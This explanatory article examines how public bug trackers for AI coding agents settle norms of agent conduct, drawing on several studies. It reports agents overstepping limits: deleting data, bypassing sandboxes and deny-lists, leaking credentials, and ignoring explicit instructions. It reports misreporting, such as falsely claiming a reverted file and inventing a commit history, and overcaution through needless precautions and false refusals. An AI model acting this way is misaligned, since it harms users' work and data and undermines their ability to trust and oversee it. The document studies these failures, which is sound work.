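# How public bug trackers settle norms for AI agent behavior

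## How an issue tracker for an AI coding agent works

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model carries out software tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. A user types a request such as "make the failing test pass", and the agent searches the project, changes some code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Three widely used agents are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google (CLI stands for command-line interface, where the user types instructions into a terminal). Each of these companies keeps a public issue tracker, a website where anyone can file a numbered report about the product and anyone can read how it was handled.

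Most reports in issue trackers describe ordinary bugs, such as a crash, a failed login or a garbled display. Agents have added another kind, here called conduct reports, in which the program ran without any error but the user objects to what it did. For example, the agent may have deleted a folder that nobody asked it to delete, or said that the tests had passed when it had never run them. A user who files a conduct report is also making a claim about how an agent should behave, and the vendor's staff and other users respond to that claim in public. Over thousands of threads, these responses may become norms, or shared expectations about what an agent may, must or must not do.

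### The model and the harness

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into three phases that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. The language model decides what to do in each phase, but it can only produce text. Ordinary software, called the harness, has to turn that text into an edited file or a running command. Anthropic's glossary says, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* makes nearly the same distinction. Strictly speaking, he writes, the agent is the decision-making loop that the model drives and the harness is the scaffold around it, though he uses "agent" and "harness" more or less interchangeably.

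*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer breakdown, based on the developer documentation of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It finds that the three tools share a design with six parts. One part covers the model's reasoning and planning and the code that calls the model. The others are the user interface, the code that assembles the prompt, the code that routes the model's requests to tools, the environment where commands run, and the memory of what has happened so far.

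The distinction between the model and the harness matters when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent edits a file that the user had told it to leave alone. The model may have received the instruction and failed to follow it. Or the harness may have dropped the instruction while compressing a long conversation to fit the model's limits, so the model didn't have it when it made the edit. The two failures look the same to the user. Zhang and colleagues classified 3,864 closed bugs and found 145 in which the model failed to follow explicit instructions and 38 in which the compression step removed critical information. Engineers can fix the compression step in code. Getting a model to follow instructions more reliably takes a different kind of work, and a vendor that uses another company's model has to do it without changing the model itself.

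### The life of a report

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to speed up a slow test suite. The project's instruction file forbids any change to a folder of measurements. The agent deletes the folder, and the tests finish faster because they have no measurements left to read. The agent then reports that the suite is fixed, and the user wants to complain.

On the front page of its *Claude Code* repository, Anthropic invites users to report problems either by typing the /bug command inside the program or by filing an issue on GitHub, which hosts the repository. The command sends feedback to Anthropic. Only the GitHub issue opens a public thread, so the tracker holds an unknown share of the complaints. According to GitHub, anyone who can read a repository can open an issue in it, so anyone with an account can open one in a public repository.

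The user then fills in a form designed by the vendor. GitHub's *Configuring issue templates for your repository* explains how maintainers (the people with permission to label, close or lock issues, here mostly the vendor's employees) can build one from text boxes, dropdown menus, checkboxes and file uploads. In *Open Source*, for instance, OpenAI asks people reporting a Codex problem to name the component they were using and, where possible, its version. Those questions suit a crash report, but for the deleted measurements a maintainer would also want the user's exact instructions and the list of commands the agent ran. Whoever writes the form decides whether it has a place for them.

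Next, someone sorts the report by attaching labels. GitHub gives every new repository a default set, which the owners can edit or delete. GitHub's *Managing labels* defines "bug" as "an unexpected problem or unintended behavior", "enhancement" as a feature request, "invalid" as an issue that is no longer relevant, and "wontfix" as one on which work will not continue. The definition of "bug" does not specify whose intention counts, and much of the arguing over conduct reports starts with that question. If a reporter without the right permission submits labels with a new issue, GitHub silently drops them.

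Other users can now comment and add reactions, such as a thumbs-up. Comments on a conduct report can be very useful, because someone may have seen the same deletion in another project or may point out that the user had switched off the permission prompts. Comments and reactions may persuade a maintainer, but they do not change the state of the issue, however many there are.

Permissions explain most of what happens from here on. A repository that belongs to an organization has five roles, called read, triage, write, maintain and admin, and a member of the public has roughly the powers of the lowest. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* contains the full list of rights. The ones that bear on a conduct report come to this:

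| Action | Reporter | Other users | Triage role | Write role and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an issue, comment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply or remove labels | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Close an issue | Own issue only | No | Any issue | Any issue |
| Reopen an issue | Only after closing it themselves | No | Any issue | Any issue |
| Mark as duplicate | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hide other people's comments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
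| Edit or delete other people's comments | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lock the conversation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Set up automated workflows | No | No | No | Yes |
| Delete the issue | No | No | No | Admin only |

Bots have no column because they have no authority of their own. Someone with write access sets up the workflow, and the bot labels, comments on or closes issues according to that person's rules. Vendors with busy trackers rely heavily on such bots, including to close issues.

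The user who filed the report about the deleted measurements can reopen it only if they closed it themselves. If a maintainer or a bot closed it, the user can comment on it and hope that someone with the triage role reads closed issues, or file a new report and risk having it marked as a duplicate.

Closing an issue takes one click. GitHub's *Closing an issue* lists the grounds for doing so as a fixed bug, feedback that somebody has acted on, or work that is not planned. Choosing a reason is optional. A developer can also close an issue by putting a keyword and the issue's number in the description of a code change.

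GitHub records a state and a state reason for each issue. The state is either open or closed. A closed issue's reason can be "completed", "not planned", "duplicate" or empty, while "reopened" applies to an issue that is open again. GitHub introduced "duplicate" as a public preview in December 2024 (GitHub, 2024), so comparisons of closures from before and after that date have to account for the change.

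There is no state reason for "working as intended", "stale" or "invalid". A maintainer who thinks the agent was entitled to delete the measurements has to say so in a comment or label, and will probably close the issue as "not planned". That is also the natural choice for an acknowledged fault that nobody has time to fix.

The last step is locking the thread, after which only collaborators and people with write access can comment, and nobody can add reactions. GitHub's *Locking conversations* presents locking as a way to defuse a heated exchange, suited to threads that are not constructive or that break a code of conduct. The person who locks the thread may give a reason, which everyone can see. Outsiders can see that the organization locked the thread, but not which employee did.

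A closed or locked thread normally stays readable, which makes the trackers useful to researchers. However, maintainers can edit and delete comments, and an administrator can delete the whole issue. Deleting an issue leaves a trace, because a program that can read the repository and requests the issue by number gets "410 Gone" instead of "404 Not Found".

### A public tracker with private decisions behind it

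A company's public GitHub repository does not necessarily contain its program's source code. Zhang and colleagues describe all three of the repositories they studied as open source, but this is wrong for Claude Code. Agent Safehouse's *Claude Code* (2026), a security analysis from February, found documentation, examples and plugins in the repository, while the agent itself was a closed, compiled program under Anthropic's commercial terms. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), Anthropic accidentally exposed the source in March by including a debugging file in a routine update, the second such leak in just over a year.

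OpenAI, by contrast, publishes the source code of the Codex command-line program under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it. A user with a complaint about the agent's conduct can therefore look up how the harness asks for permission and read prompt files written for particular models. The same tracker also takes reports about the Codex editor extension and web version, whose source OpenAI does not publish, so some threads may concern code that nobody outside the company can inspect.

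Publishing an agent's code does not give outsiders a say in decisions about it either. OpenAI welcomes bug reports and root-cause analyses for Codex but accepts no outside code, because it says good changes require knowledge of the system's constraints and "visibility into the project's roadmap". Anthropic does merge outside contributions to its Claude Code repository. Good First Issue's *Claude Code*, a page on a site that helps volunteers find projects, counted 14 merged in 30 days out of 22 proposed. But the repository does not contain the agent, so those contributions cannot have changed how the agent behaves.

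Users of Gemini CLI could read all of its code but had no say in whether Google would keep running it for them. The tool is open source under Apache 2.0, and Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review* still noted weekly releases in October 2026. But on 18 June 2026 it stopped serving individual Google accounts, as Google confirms in *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Organizations with Standard or Enterprise licences and people paying for an API key kept their access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). Google directed everyone else to a successor, Antigravity CLI, which FOSS Force (2026) described as proprietary.

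Some vendors take complaints on a forum instead. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, handles bug reports this way, and Google (2026) directed feedback on Antigravity CLI to a community forum. Forum posts can be less structured than issues. In the thread *Is it possible to keep gemini-cli without merging it with antigravity-cli?* on Google's developer forum, one user complains in a single paragraph about basic functions, usage limits and the decision to replace the tool, and another replies in sympathy. The complaint is clear, but it would be hard to label and does not carry GitHub's closure reasons, so research on the trackers mostly leaves such material out.

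### How large the trackers are

In a study that appeared in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues counted 14,804 issues for Claude Code, 7,988 for Gemini CLI and 3,883 for Codex. The bugs they then examined had all been closed by 12 December 2025. More recent totals are scarce. The aggregator Good First Issue had indexed about 21,500 Claude Code issues in September 2026, but this is not GitHub's own total and may follow different counting rules. GitHub's programming interface treats every pull request (a proposed code change) as an issue, so counts that don't exclude pull requests are too high.

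The totals are a poor guide to which agent behaves worst, since they depend on how many people use each tool and how readily those people complain. They also cover everything from feature requests to login errors. When the researchers kept only closed issues with a bug label, they had 3,536 for Claude Code (about a quarter of all its issues), 1,897 for Codex (about half) and 618 for Gemini CLI (under 8%). The three teams probably label and close reports differently, since Gemini CLI's users are unlikely to have run into so few bugs. A bug label is also only a first guess. The researchers read the remaining issues and discarded another 36%, including duplicates, reports about abandoned features, and cases where the user had made the mistake.

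### What a conduct report asks

For a crash report, people usually need to establish only whether the program fails as described, but the report about the deleted measurements raises three questions, and different people can answer them.

When a user reports that the agent deleted a folder, the people reading the report need to establish whether it did. The user's account is some evidence, but a log of the agent's commands is much better. Repeating the request may not help, because the same model can act differently the next time. Other users can help if they have seen something similar, as can anyone who spots that the user's own script removed the folder.

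Presumably nobody at the vendor wanted the agent to delete this particular folder. But somebody may have decided that the agent should delete files without asking when a user has granted it broad permissions, and the deletion may follow from that decision. Where the source is public, an outsider can see that the harness allows such a command. The vendor knows whether anyone chose to allow it, and why, but the user can only infer this.

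A report can also raise the question of whether the agent's behavior should be allowed. A vendor can confirm that the agent did exactly what its designers intended, and the user can still reply that no agent should delete data its instructions told it to protect. Reading the log or the source code won't settle that disagreement. Everyone in the thread may have a view, but only people with the triage role or higher can close someone else's report, and GitHub gives them the same short menu for closing it whichever of the three questions they had in mind.

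## What counts as a bug when the product is an agent

To call a program's behavior a fault, a person needs some standard that the behavior failed to meet. People who argue about a coding agent often agree on what it did and differ over the standard. Four standards cover most of the ground. An agent's behavior can depart from:

- what the developer intended;
- what the documentation describes;
- what the user told the agent to do;
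- what a reasonable user would expect.

The agent that deleted a folder of measurements to speed up a test suite violated the user's instructions, because the project's instruction file had put the folder off limits. Without that line, the user would have had to argue that the deletion violated reasonable expectations, since nobody wants to lose their data for faster tests.

The list has a forerunner from 2010, well before AI agents. Chilana, Ko and Wobbrock classified 1,000 bug reports from Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, by the expectation each reporter thought the software had violated, and found seven kinds. Ko and Chilana (2010), in *user feedback in software evolution*, group them under developers' intents and users' expectations. The intents cover the rules of the programming language (which a crash breaks), the project's own specification and industry standards. The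 expectations come from the reporter, the wider user community, the conventions of similar programs and the behavior of earlier versions.

None of the seven is an instruction from the user, because people don't give a browser instructions in prose. An agent's user writes a new requirement with every request, and can file a bug report if the agent doesn't meet it.

The choice of standard may affect what happens to a report. Chilana and colleagues found that bugs described as violating the community's expectations were more likely to be fixed than those described as violating personal ones. This is only a correlation, and people may well appeal to the community when a problem is in fact widespread. The categories are also not clear-cut, since the coders agreed on them only about 75% of the time.

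### A bug is a judgment

Researchers had trouble defining bugs long before agents existed. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) studied 7,401 issue reports from five open-source Java projects, all closed and marked as fixed. Herzig read every report and sorted it by the work developers had done to resolve it. Without seeing Herzig's answers, Just re-read the 3,093 reports that seemed miscategorized, and the two settled their 340 disagreements together.

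A third of the reports filed as bugs (33.8%) were not bugs under the study's rules. About 9% of all the reports had led to an improvement, 5% to a correction of the documentation, 4% to a new feature and 3% to a reorganization of the code. Another 13% fell into a mixed category that included work on tests. This was a problem for researchers who used bug reports to predict where faults would occur, because 39% of the files that looked defective had never had a bug.

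Herzig and colleagues suspected that users and developers see bugs differently. The reporter picks the category, often on a form that defaults to "bug", and tends to consider every problem a bug. The developer knows what kind of repair the problem needed but has little reason to correct the label afterwards. The researchers thought the developer "would be the right person" to categorize reports.

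Whether a report counted as a bug depended heavily on the researchers' rules. They classed a crash caused by a missing value as a bug, and a request to bring a feature into line with its documentation as an improvement. When a user of the Tomcat web server complained that the program ignored a setting, the developers corrected the spelling of the setting's name in the documentation, and the researchers classed the report as a documentation request.

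*Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) objects that these guidelines leave open who has to agree that a behavior is desirable. For example, if a statistics program has an error message that seems clear to the developer but confuses the user, the developer may call it desired behavior while the user calls it a usability bug. The objection is fair, although Herzig and colleagues did acknowledge that categories depend on the observer's perspective. They also looked only at reports that developers had agreed to act on, so their one-third figure for mislabelled reports leaves out those that developers rejected.

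A definition that counts a report as a bug only if it requires a change to the source code to correct the program's behavior would fit agents badly. If a vendor stops an agent from ignoring instructions by training a better model, the source code may not change, and the report would not count as a bug.

In *What Is a 'Bug'?*, Widder and Le Goues (2024) ask who gets to decide what counts as a bug. They observe that most definitions compare what a program does with what its developer intended. The essay's preprint, *What is a "bug"?* (2024), notes that making this comparison precisely would require a full specification, which software rarely has. Researchers therefore use substitutes. In work on automatic program repair, for instance, they treat a failing test as a bug and consider the bug fixed once the program passes. But tests also fail because they are unreliable or because the code breaks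 a style rule, and people don't ordinarily call those failures bugs.

Teams also receive more reports than they can handle. Some keep an error budget, an amount of failure they accept to avoid slowing development too much. Shipping any software therefore means repeatedly deciding which faults to leave in. Widder and Le Goues grant that maintainers, as experts on their own software, may be well placed to mark a report as invalid or as one they won't fix, but they deny that this expertise makes the decision objective.

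They don't think the developer's intention settles what counts as a bug either. They cite Hyrum's law, which holds that with enough users, somebody will depend on every behavior a system has, intended or not. A team may leave a genuine mistake in place because a vocal group relies on it. They conclude that bugs "become meaningful only when people agree", and people with power, such as clients with money and engineers with technical knowledge, do much to bring about that agreement. They cite a study of 115 software engineers, many of whom struggled to get support for fixing even straightforward bugs, sometimes because the client hadn't asked for the fix.

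Widder and Le Goues still think some behavior is clearly a bug. They describe food delivery robots in Pittsburgh that waited on curb ramps for the crossing signal and left wheelchair users stranded in traffic lanes. "This is surely a bug", they write, although the robots may have been doing exactly what their makers had programmed. They base this judgment, with some confidence, on what people can reasonably expect of a robot. They object to the idea that the developer's answer about what counts as a bug is neutral. That claim is more modest than the talk of subjectivity suggests, and harder to dispute.

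### How agents strain each standard

In ordinary software, people can usually trace the developer's intention by asking whoever wrote the line that deletes a file. When a language model deletes a folder, there is no such line to trace, because the deletion results from the combination of its training data, the kinds of answer its developers rewarded and the general instructions they wrote. The developers can honestly say that they wanted an agent that tidies up after itself but never wanted it to delete that folder, so whether the behavior was intended depends on how broadly one describes it.

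Randomness makes it harder to decide what counts as a bug. A model might follow an instruction nineteen times and break it the twentieth. If the vendor knows the failure rate and releases the model anyway, it has accepted some failures, much as a team with an error budget accepts some outages, but it hasn't chosen for any particular run to fail.

Documentation works well for things a writer can list, such as the commands that need permission. No writer can list everything an agent should refrain from doing in every project, so documentation on conduct tends to be general. Anthropic's description of Claude Code includes a phase in which the agent verifies its results. An agent that skips this phase has arguably departed from the documentation, but it is less clear whether one that verifies its results badly has done so. A vendor can also remove a mismatch between a product and its documentation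 by rewriting the documentation, as the Tomcat developers did. This is sometimes the right fix. Zhang and colleagues traced 64 of the bugs they studied to inaccurate documentation that had led users to set up the tool incorrectly.

The user's instruction is an incomplete standard for judging a bug, even though its words are in the log, because ordinary language leaves things out and an agent usually has several sets of instructions at once, from the user, the project's files and the vendor. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex session in which the main agent started a helper agent. The harness gave the helper a copy of the main agent's history, followed by a note to treat the next message as its own task. The helper ignored the note, followed the instructions in the copied history and tried to start helpers of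 its own.

People normally base reasonable expectations of a program on similar programs and earlier versions. But agents are too new to have settled conventions, and a change of model can alter an agent's behavior from one day to the next. Users also disagree about what is reasonable. In *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File (2026)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one commenter asks the complainant why they approved the deletion, since by default the user has to approve every change. To this commenter, a reasonable user reads each request before approving it. A user who has already answered dozens of prompts that day might disagree.

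### Where researchers draw the line

Anyone who wants to count agent bugs has to settle these questions. Zhang and colleagues checked which issues labeled as bugs described real defects. Two of the researchers read the issues independently, and two more joined the discussion when the first two disagreed.

The two researchers' readings agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, which is high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They mostly reached the same answers when they applied the same rules, but users and vendors might still have rejected those rules.

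The researchers then built a set of categories from 200 issues per tool and extended it to all 3,864 bugs:

| Type of bug | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 2,587 | 67.0% |
| Usability and interface | 690 | 17.9% |
| Compatibility | 294 | 7.6% |
| Performance | 227 | 5.9% |
| Security | 66 | 1.7% |

They define a functional bug as one that prevents a core capability from "working as intended", so their definition starts with the developer's intent. They exempt the model's inherent inaccuracies, such as wrong output or a misunderstood instruction. These inaccuracies "could not essentially be a bug", because they show only that the model's predictions are unstable. However, they allow that it could be a functional problem if the tool consistently goes wrong under different prompts with the same meaning.

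This makes sense, because one bad answer tells an engineer very little, and a rule that counted each one as a bug would make every model permanently defective. But a consistency test measures how often something happens, not how much harm it does, so an agent that wiped a user's data once in a thousand sessions would pass. Zhang and colleagues probably didn't want that result, since their security category covers unintended destructive actions without requiring consistency.

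They also probably couldn't have applied the test, because they lacked the resources to reproduce the bugs and a single report seldom shows how the agent would respond to the same request worded differently. Yet their dataset includes the 145 cases of ignored instructions, along with 122 of incorrect or misleading output. Some of those threads may have contained evidence of a consistent failure, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

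Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineering causes most of the trouble. They attribute 37.3% of the bugs to integration and configuration errors and only 10% (385 bugs) to the AI's logic and behavior. But the 10% rests on a definition that tends to exclude the model's failures. They also suspect that users under-report these failures, because people complain about whatever blocks their work and often tolerate or correct a mediocre answer. The share of bad behavior in everyday use could therefore be much higher.

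Chen and colleagues use a different criterion in the July 2026 study that includes the runaway helper. They define an agent-reactive bug as one that appears only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly. Inspecting the model or the harness alone won't reveal it.

In one of their Gemini CLI examples, the model wrote a commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a saved change. The message contained backticks, which programmers put around code. The harness passed the message to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The shell treated the text between the backticks as a command, and the words disappeared from the message. The model had written nothing wrong, and a message without backticks would have gone through.

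To find such bugs, Chen and colleagues collected 32,373 issues from Codex, Gemini CLI and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They filtered out feature requests, questions and bugs that could not involve a call to the model, which left 11,288. Then they kept the 3,037 with enough discussion to analyse. For Codex and Gemini CLI, this meant a linked code change or comments from at least three people besides the reporter. Two of the researchers read these issues by hand and identified 255 agent-reactive bugs, or 8.4%. That share applies to issues that attracted attention and might be quite different among the rest. The sample also leaves out Claude Code, whose source is closed.

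The most common symptom was the silent error (108 cases), in which the agent seems to work normally but produces a wrong result without warning. There were also 71 crashes, 34 cases where an error message appeared in place of normal output, 33 loops of repeated attempts and 9 hangs. In one silent error, Codex described starting an application, opening the browser's developer tools and checking the network traffic. The user had never given it access to the relevant tools, and the harness had no record of these steps.

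Ignored instructions were the most common trigger, accounting for 67 bugs, 54 of which were silent. Of the 20 bugs that began with the model making a false statement about what it had done or observed, 18 were silent. The harness can check whether a response has the right form, but a fluent false statement passes that check. Conduct reports are therefore likely to depend on users who compare the agent's account with the log or the files.

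The harness also affects whether a model's mistake looks like broken software or a stubborn agent. When a model gave a tool an unexpected value, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model so it could try again, and in 13 of 29 cases it ended up in a loop.

Under this approach, the product is still at fault when the model is unreliable, since a better harness might have contained the mistake. It is hard to know how much the harness should be expected to do. In 168 of the 255 issues, users either complained about the harness or submitted a code change for it. Developers merged a harness change in 62 issues and explicitly blamed the model in 39. In 116 others, they joined the discussion but did neither.

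One user reported that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file without permission, and suggested that the harness check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". The developer disagreed with the user about where to fix the problem, but did not defend the overwriting. Chen and colleagues found 19 direct clashes of this sort in 255 issues, or 7%, which is fewer than their emphasis might suggest, although 10 of the 19 concerned ignored instructions.

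### Two reports and four standards

The standards can conflict when applied to a single session. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among reports of this kind. They quote at length from Claude Code issue #8549, which concerns a session in September 2025. The user was patching a live system on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's machines, and told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent modified a configuration file, and the system failed to start.

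When the user pointed this out, the agent said it had reverted the file and that a comparison of versions showed no changes, but the changes were still there. The agent also added a software library without checking that it would run on Cloudflare Workers. The live system crashed, and the user had to restore an earlier version in a hurry.

The other report is kingarrrt's *agent deletes user's .git* (Gemini CLI issue #19729). Git records the history of a project's changes in a folder called .git. The user wanted help with a submodule, a Git repository nested inside another. The agent renamed the nested repository's .git folder to .git.bak as a backup, repaired the submodule, and then deleted the backup during cleanup without asking. This erased the repository's local history, which the user recovered only because the file system had been taking snapshots.

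| What the agent did | Developer's intent | Documentation | User's instruction | Reasonable expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the configuration file (#8549) | Probably a fault | No clear answer | Fault | Fault |
| Said that it had reverted the file (#8549) | Almost certainly a fault | No clear answer | Fault, if the user's objection was an order | Fault |
| Added an unsuitable library (#8549) | Probably an accepted risk | No clear answer | No fault | Disputed |
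| Deleted the backup (#19729) | Depends on the description | No clear answer | No stated breach | Fault, with some room for argument |

The column for intent is partly guesswork, because outsiders can't know for certain what the companies intended. Anthropic is very unlikely to want an agent that misreports its own work. But every vendor knows that its model will sometimes write code that doesn't run, and sells the product on that understanding. Google probably wanted Gemini CLI to remove leftover files after a repair, but surely did not want it to remove a user's history. kingarrrt blames the agent's "cleanup logic" but doesn't point to any code that a programmer wrote for this purpose, and the model may have generated the cleanup step itself.

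One session is not enough evidence for anything in #8549 to count as a bug under Zhang and colleagues' consistency test. However, the deleted backup would probably still qualify as a security bug, because their examples include a destructive operation on a repository without proper confirmation.

Documentation is of little use here. Neither kingarrrt nor the quoted passages of #8549 mention a documented promise that the agent broke. If Google's documentation says the harness asks before it runs a deletion command, we would still need to know whether the user had switched that off. The report lists the program's version and shows that the user ran it without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what commands can reach. It does not give the approval settings, which would only show whether the harness had skipped a prompt, not whether an agent should treat a backup of version history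 as rubbish.

Judging the agent by the user's instruction leads to the clearest and strangest verdicts in the table. The change to the configuration file clearly broke the instruction. But adding the library that brought down the live system fully complied with it, because the agent had only added new code. The Gemini CLI user asked for a repair and, as far as the report shows, gave no instruction about the backup, so deleting it did not violate the letter of the request.

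In such cases, the judgment depends mostly on what people can reasonably expect. Anybody would expect an agent that says it has reverted a file to have reverted it. The library is more debatable. Some programmers would expect the agent to check what the service can run, while others would say that people who put untested code on a live system should expect trouble. The second view is weaker here because the user complained that the agent had pushed the code without waiting for them to verify it. As for the deleted backup, a careful developer would first have checked whether the folder held the only copy of anything, although deleting it can be defended, since many developers remove such folders once a repair has worked and an agent that never did so would leave clutter everywhere.

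kingarrrt asked Google to turn this expectation into rules. One would forbid the agent to delete backups of user data. Another would require explicit confirmation before it deletes anything else. Both make an exception for temporary files that the agent itself created during the session, and this exception could let the same accident happen again. The agent had created .git.bak, in a sense, by renaming a folder, and it had already classed the result as a temporary product of the session. The name was the agent's and the contents were the user's. To protect the folder reliably, a rule would have to take account of where the contents came from, which is harder to write down and harder for a harness to check.

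## What users report as unacceptable conduct

The user who lost a repository's history asked Google to forbid Gemini CLI from deleting backups. That request is good evidence of what the user expected, but one person's expectations may be unusual, so it is weak evidence of a norm. The evidence is stronger when people who don't know each other keep making the same complaint, and stronger still when others accept it, for example when the vendor apologizes instead of arguing, or when people who never had the accident say they would want the same rule. Recurrence isn't enough by itself, because thousands of users might complain about a usage limit that most other users consider fair.

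### Counting the failures

Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often operational safety failures recur in AI coding systems, meaning unintended harm during ordinary work, as opposed to harm that somebody had tried to provoke. They started with 19 systems, dropped six whose trackers mostly concerned interface and setup problems, and collected 16,586 issues from the repositories of the other 13. Three open-weight language models narrowed these to 789 candidates. The lead author and two annotators read the candidates and kept 547, about 3% of the issues collected. They discarded setup errors, feature requests framed as safety concerns, and functional bugs with no operational impact.

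The annotators trained on 100 issues and then independently coded sets of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the lead author had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 on one set and 1.00 on the other. The sets are small, but people can evidently learn to apply the categories consistently. The researchers call the failures confirmed because they read the reports and judged them genuine. But the reports are users' own accounts, often without the exact prompt, so consistent coding doesn't show that each agent did what its user described.

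They sorted the failures into a scheme of 33 risk types, which also draws on 185 research papers. A single report can fall under several types, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The table gives the eight most common types, plus false refusals:

| Type of failure | Reports | Share of 547 | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | 221 | 40.4% | Broke an explicit instruction |
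| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | Permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorization |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | Got around an access control, a deny-list or a sandbox |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | Lost track of the project's state or of earlier constraints |
| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | Claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something |
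| Fabrication | 53 | 9.7% | Produced false evidence, such as an invented log |
| False assurance | 50 | 9.1% | Presented flawed or unchecked work as sound |
| Secrets leakage | 44 | 8.0% | Exposed credentials or other sensitive data |
| False refusal | 12 | 2.2% | Treated a legitimate request as a policy violation |

The researchers use words like "deception" for what the agent wrote, without claiming that the model meant to mislead anyone.

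In one report, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that didn't work. In another, an agent asked to debug an authorization error searched the developer's machine for credentials and put them into a command, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. In a third, an agent invented a Git commit history to explain a crash that its own changes had caused.

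Al Hasan and Biswas graded the harm on a scale adapted from one that security researchers use for software vulnerabilities. It runs from 1 (a trivial matter of style) through 3 (silent degradation, such as disabling a check to get past a failing test) to 5 (immediate, irreversible harm). They rated 176 reports as high (4) and 150 as critical (5), together almost 60% of the 547 reports. These scores measure consequences, which depend partly on luck. The same conduct would have deserved a higher score if the Gemini CLI user had lacked snapshots to restore from.

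More than 65% of the failures occurred while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Bug fixing accounted for 125 constraint violations and 77 destructive operations, while setup accounted for 90 constraint violations and 65 destructive operations. Documentation work had only 46 failures of any type, and optimization had 18. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the danger grows with an agent's power to change things, and they want stricter limits on agents doing such tasks.

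This is plausible, but the counts can't establish it, because people may ask agents to fix bugs far more often than to optimize code. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that they cannot estimate the chance of failure for any task. Their severity figures are somewhat better evidence. About two-thirds of the failures in bug fixing and setup were rated high or critical, compared with less than half in documentation and optimization, though these figures cover only the failures that users reported.

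### The expectations behind the complaints

Most of these complaints imply one of three expectations:

- An agent should stay within the user's instructions and the permissions it has.
- An agent should ask before it does something the user can't undo.
- An agent should report truthfully what it did and what it checked.

Constraint violations and authorization bypasses breach the expectation that agents follow instructions. Destructive operations mostly breach the expectation that agents ask before doing something that can't be undone, although some users who have lost a folder would prefer an outright ban to a question. "Can't undo" has to cover more than deletion, since nobody can take back a leaked password. In one case, an agent set up a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, and the user found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

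Deception, fabrication and false assurance all breach the expectation that agents report truthfully. Al Hasan and Biswas count 189 incidents across the three, but they seem to have added up the counts for each label, so the number of separate reports may be lower.

Their data cover what the user wanted, what the agent did and what harm followed, but not how other users or the vendor replied, so they show little about whether anyone else accepts these expectations. Surveying developers who aren't complaining about a particular incident helps answer that question. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 51% said they step in when an agent changes more than they requested. The survey also found that 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code,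 and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Another common complaint, from 41%, was that they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

The sample is not representative. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, and they kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and a few self-declared bots. Still, these developers describe the same boundaries as the people filing issues, even though they were not reacting to a specific incident such as a deleted folder. Most wanted the agent to check in before critical changes, but about a third did not choose that option. Truthful reporting is probably the closest to an established norm, since it is hard to imagine a user who wants to be told that failing tests have passed.

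### Complaints about too much caution

Users also object to overcautious agents, which can still disobey instructions and destroy work. In one of the 12 false refusals, a developer was building a filter to keep offensive usernames off a site, which required a list of offensive words. The agent treated the list as a policy violation and proposed to change it. The developer selected "No", but the agent deleted the code anyway.

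Comparing twelve with 134 destructive operations is unfair because Al Hasan and Biswas excluded functional bugs that had no operational impact. An agent that asks forty needless questions does no damage that would qualify it for their data.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests for needless precautions with 200 pairs of programming tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one fact that makes some precaution unnecessary, such as that the project can regenerate a file or that the user has already made a final decision. The task always states this as a fact ("this is the final version") and never as an order ("do not add checks"), so the agent has to draw the conclusion itself.

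Across eight models and 9,600 runs, agents still took a precaution in 24.2% of runs where a fact made it unnecessary, half the 48.4% rate without that fact. With the fact, the rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Some agents made unneeded backups or kept repeating tests, and others asked the user to reconfirm a decision.

Twenty developers then rated 800 of the runs, all of which had completed the task, without knowing which model had produced them. They scored runs with needless precautions 1.27 points lower on a five-point scale than the other runs, and would have accepted the result unchanged in 38% of cases, compared with 78% for the others. However, the developers saw only tasks designed to make the precaution unnecessary, so the ratings don't cover runs in which a missing backup led to the loss of a week's work.

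The two sets of complaints conflict because an agent has to decide, before anyone knows the outcome, whether to ask the user. Let *p* be the probability that the user would object to an action, *L* the loss if the agent goes ahead and the user does object, and *c* the loss from interrupting the user with a question. Ignoring other factors, the agent should ask when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

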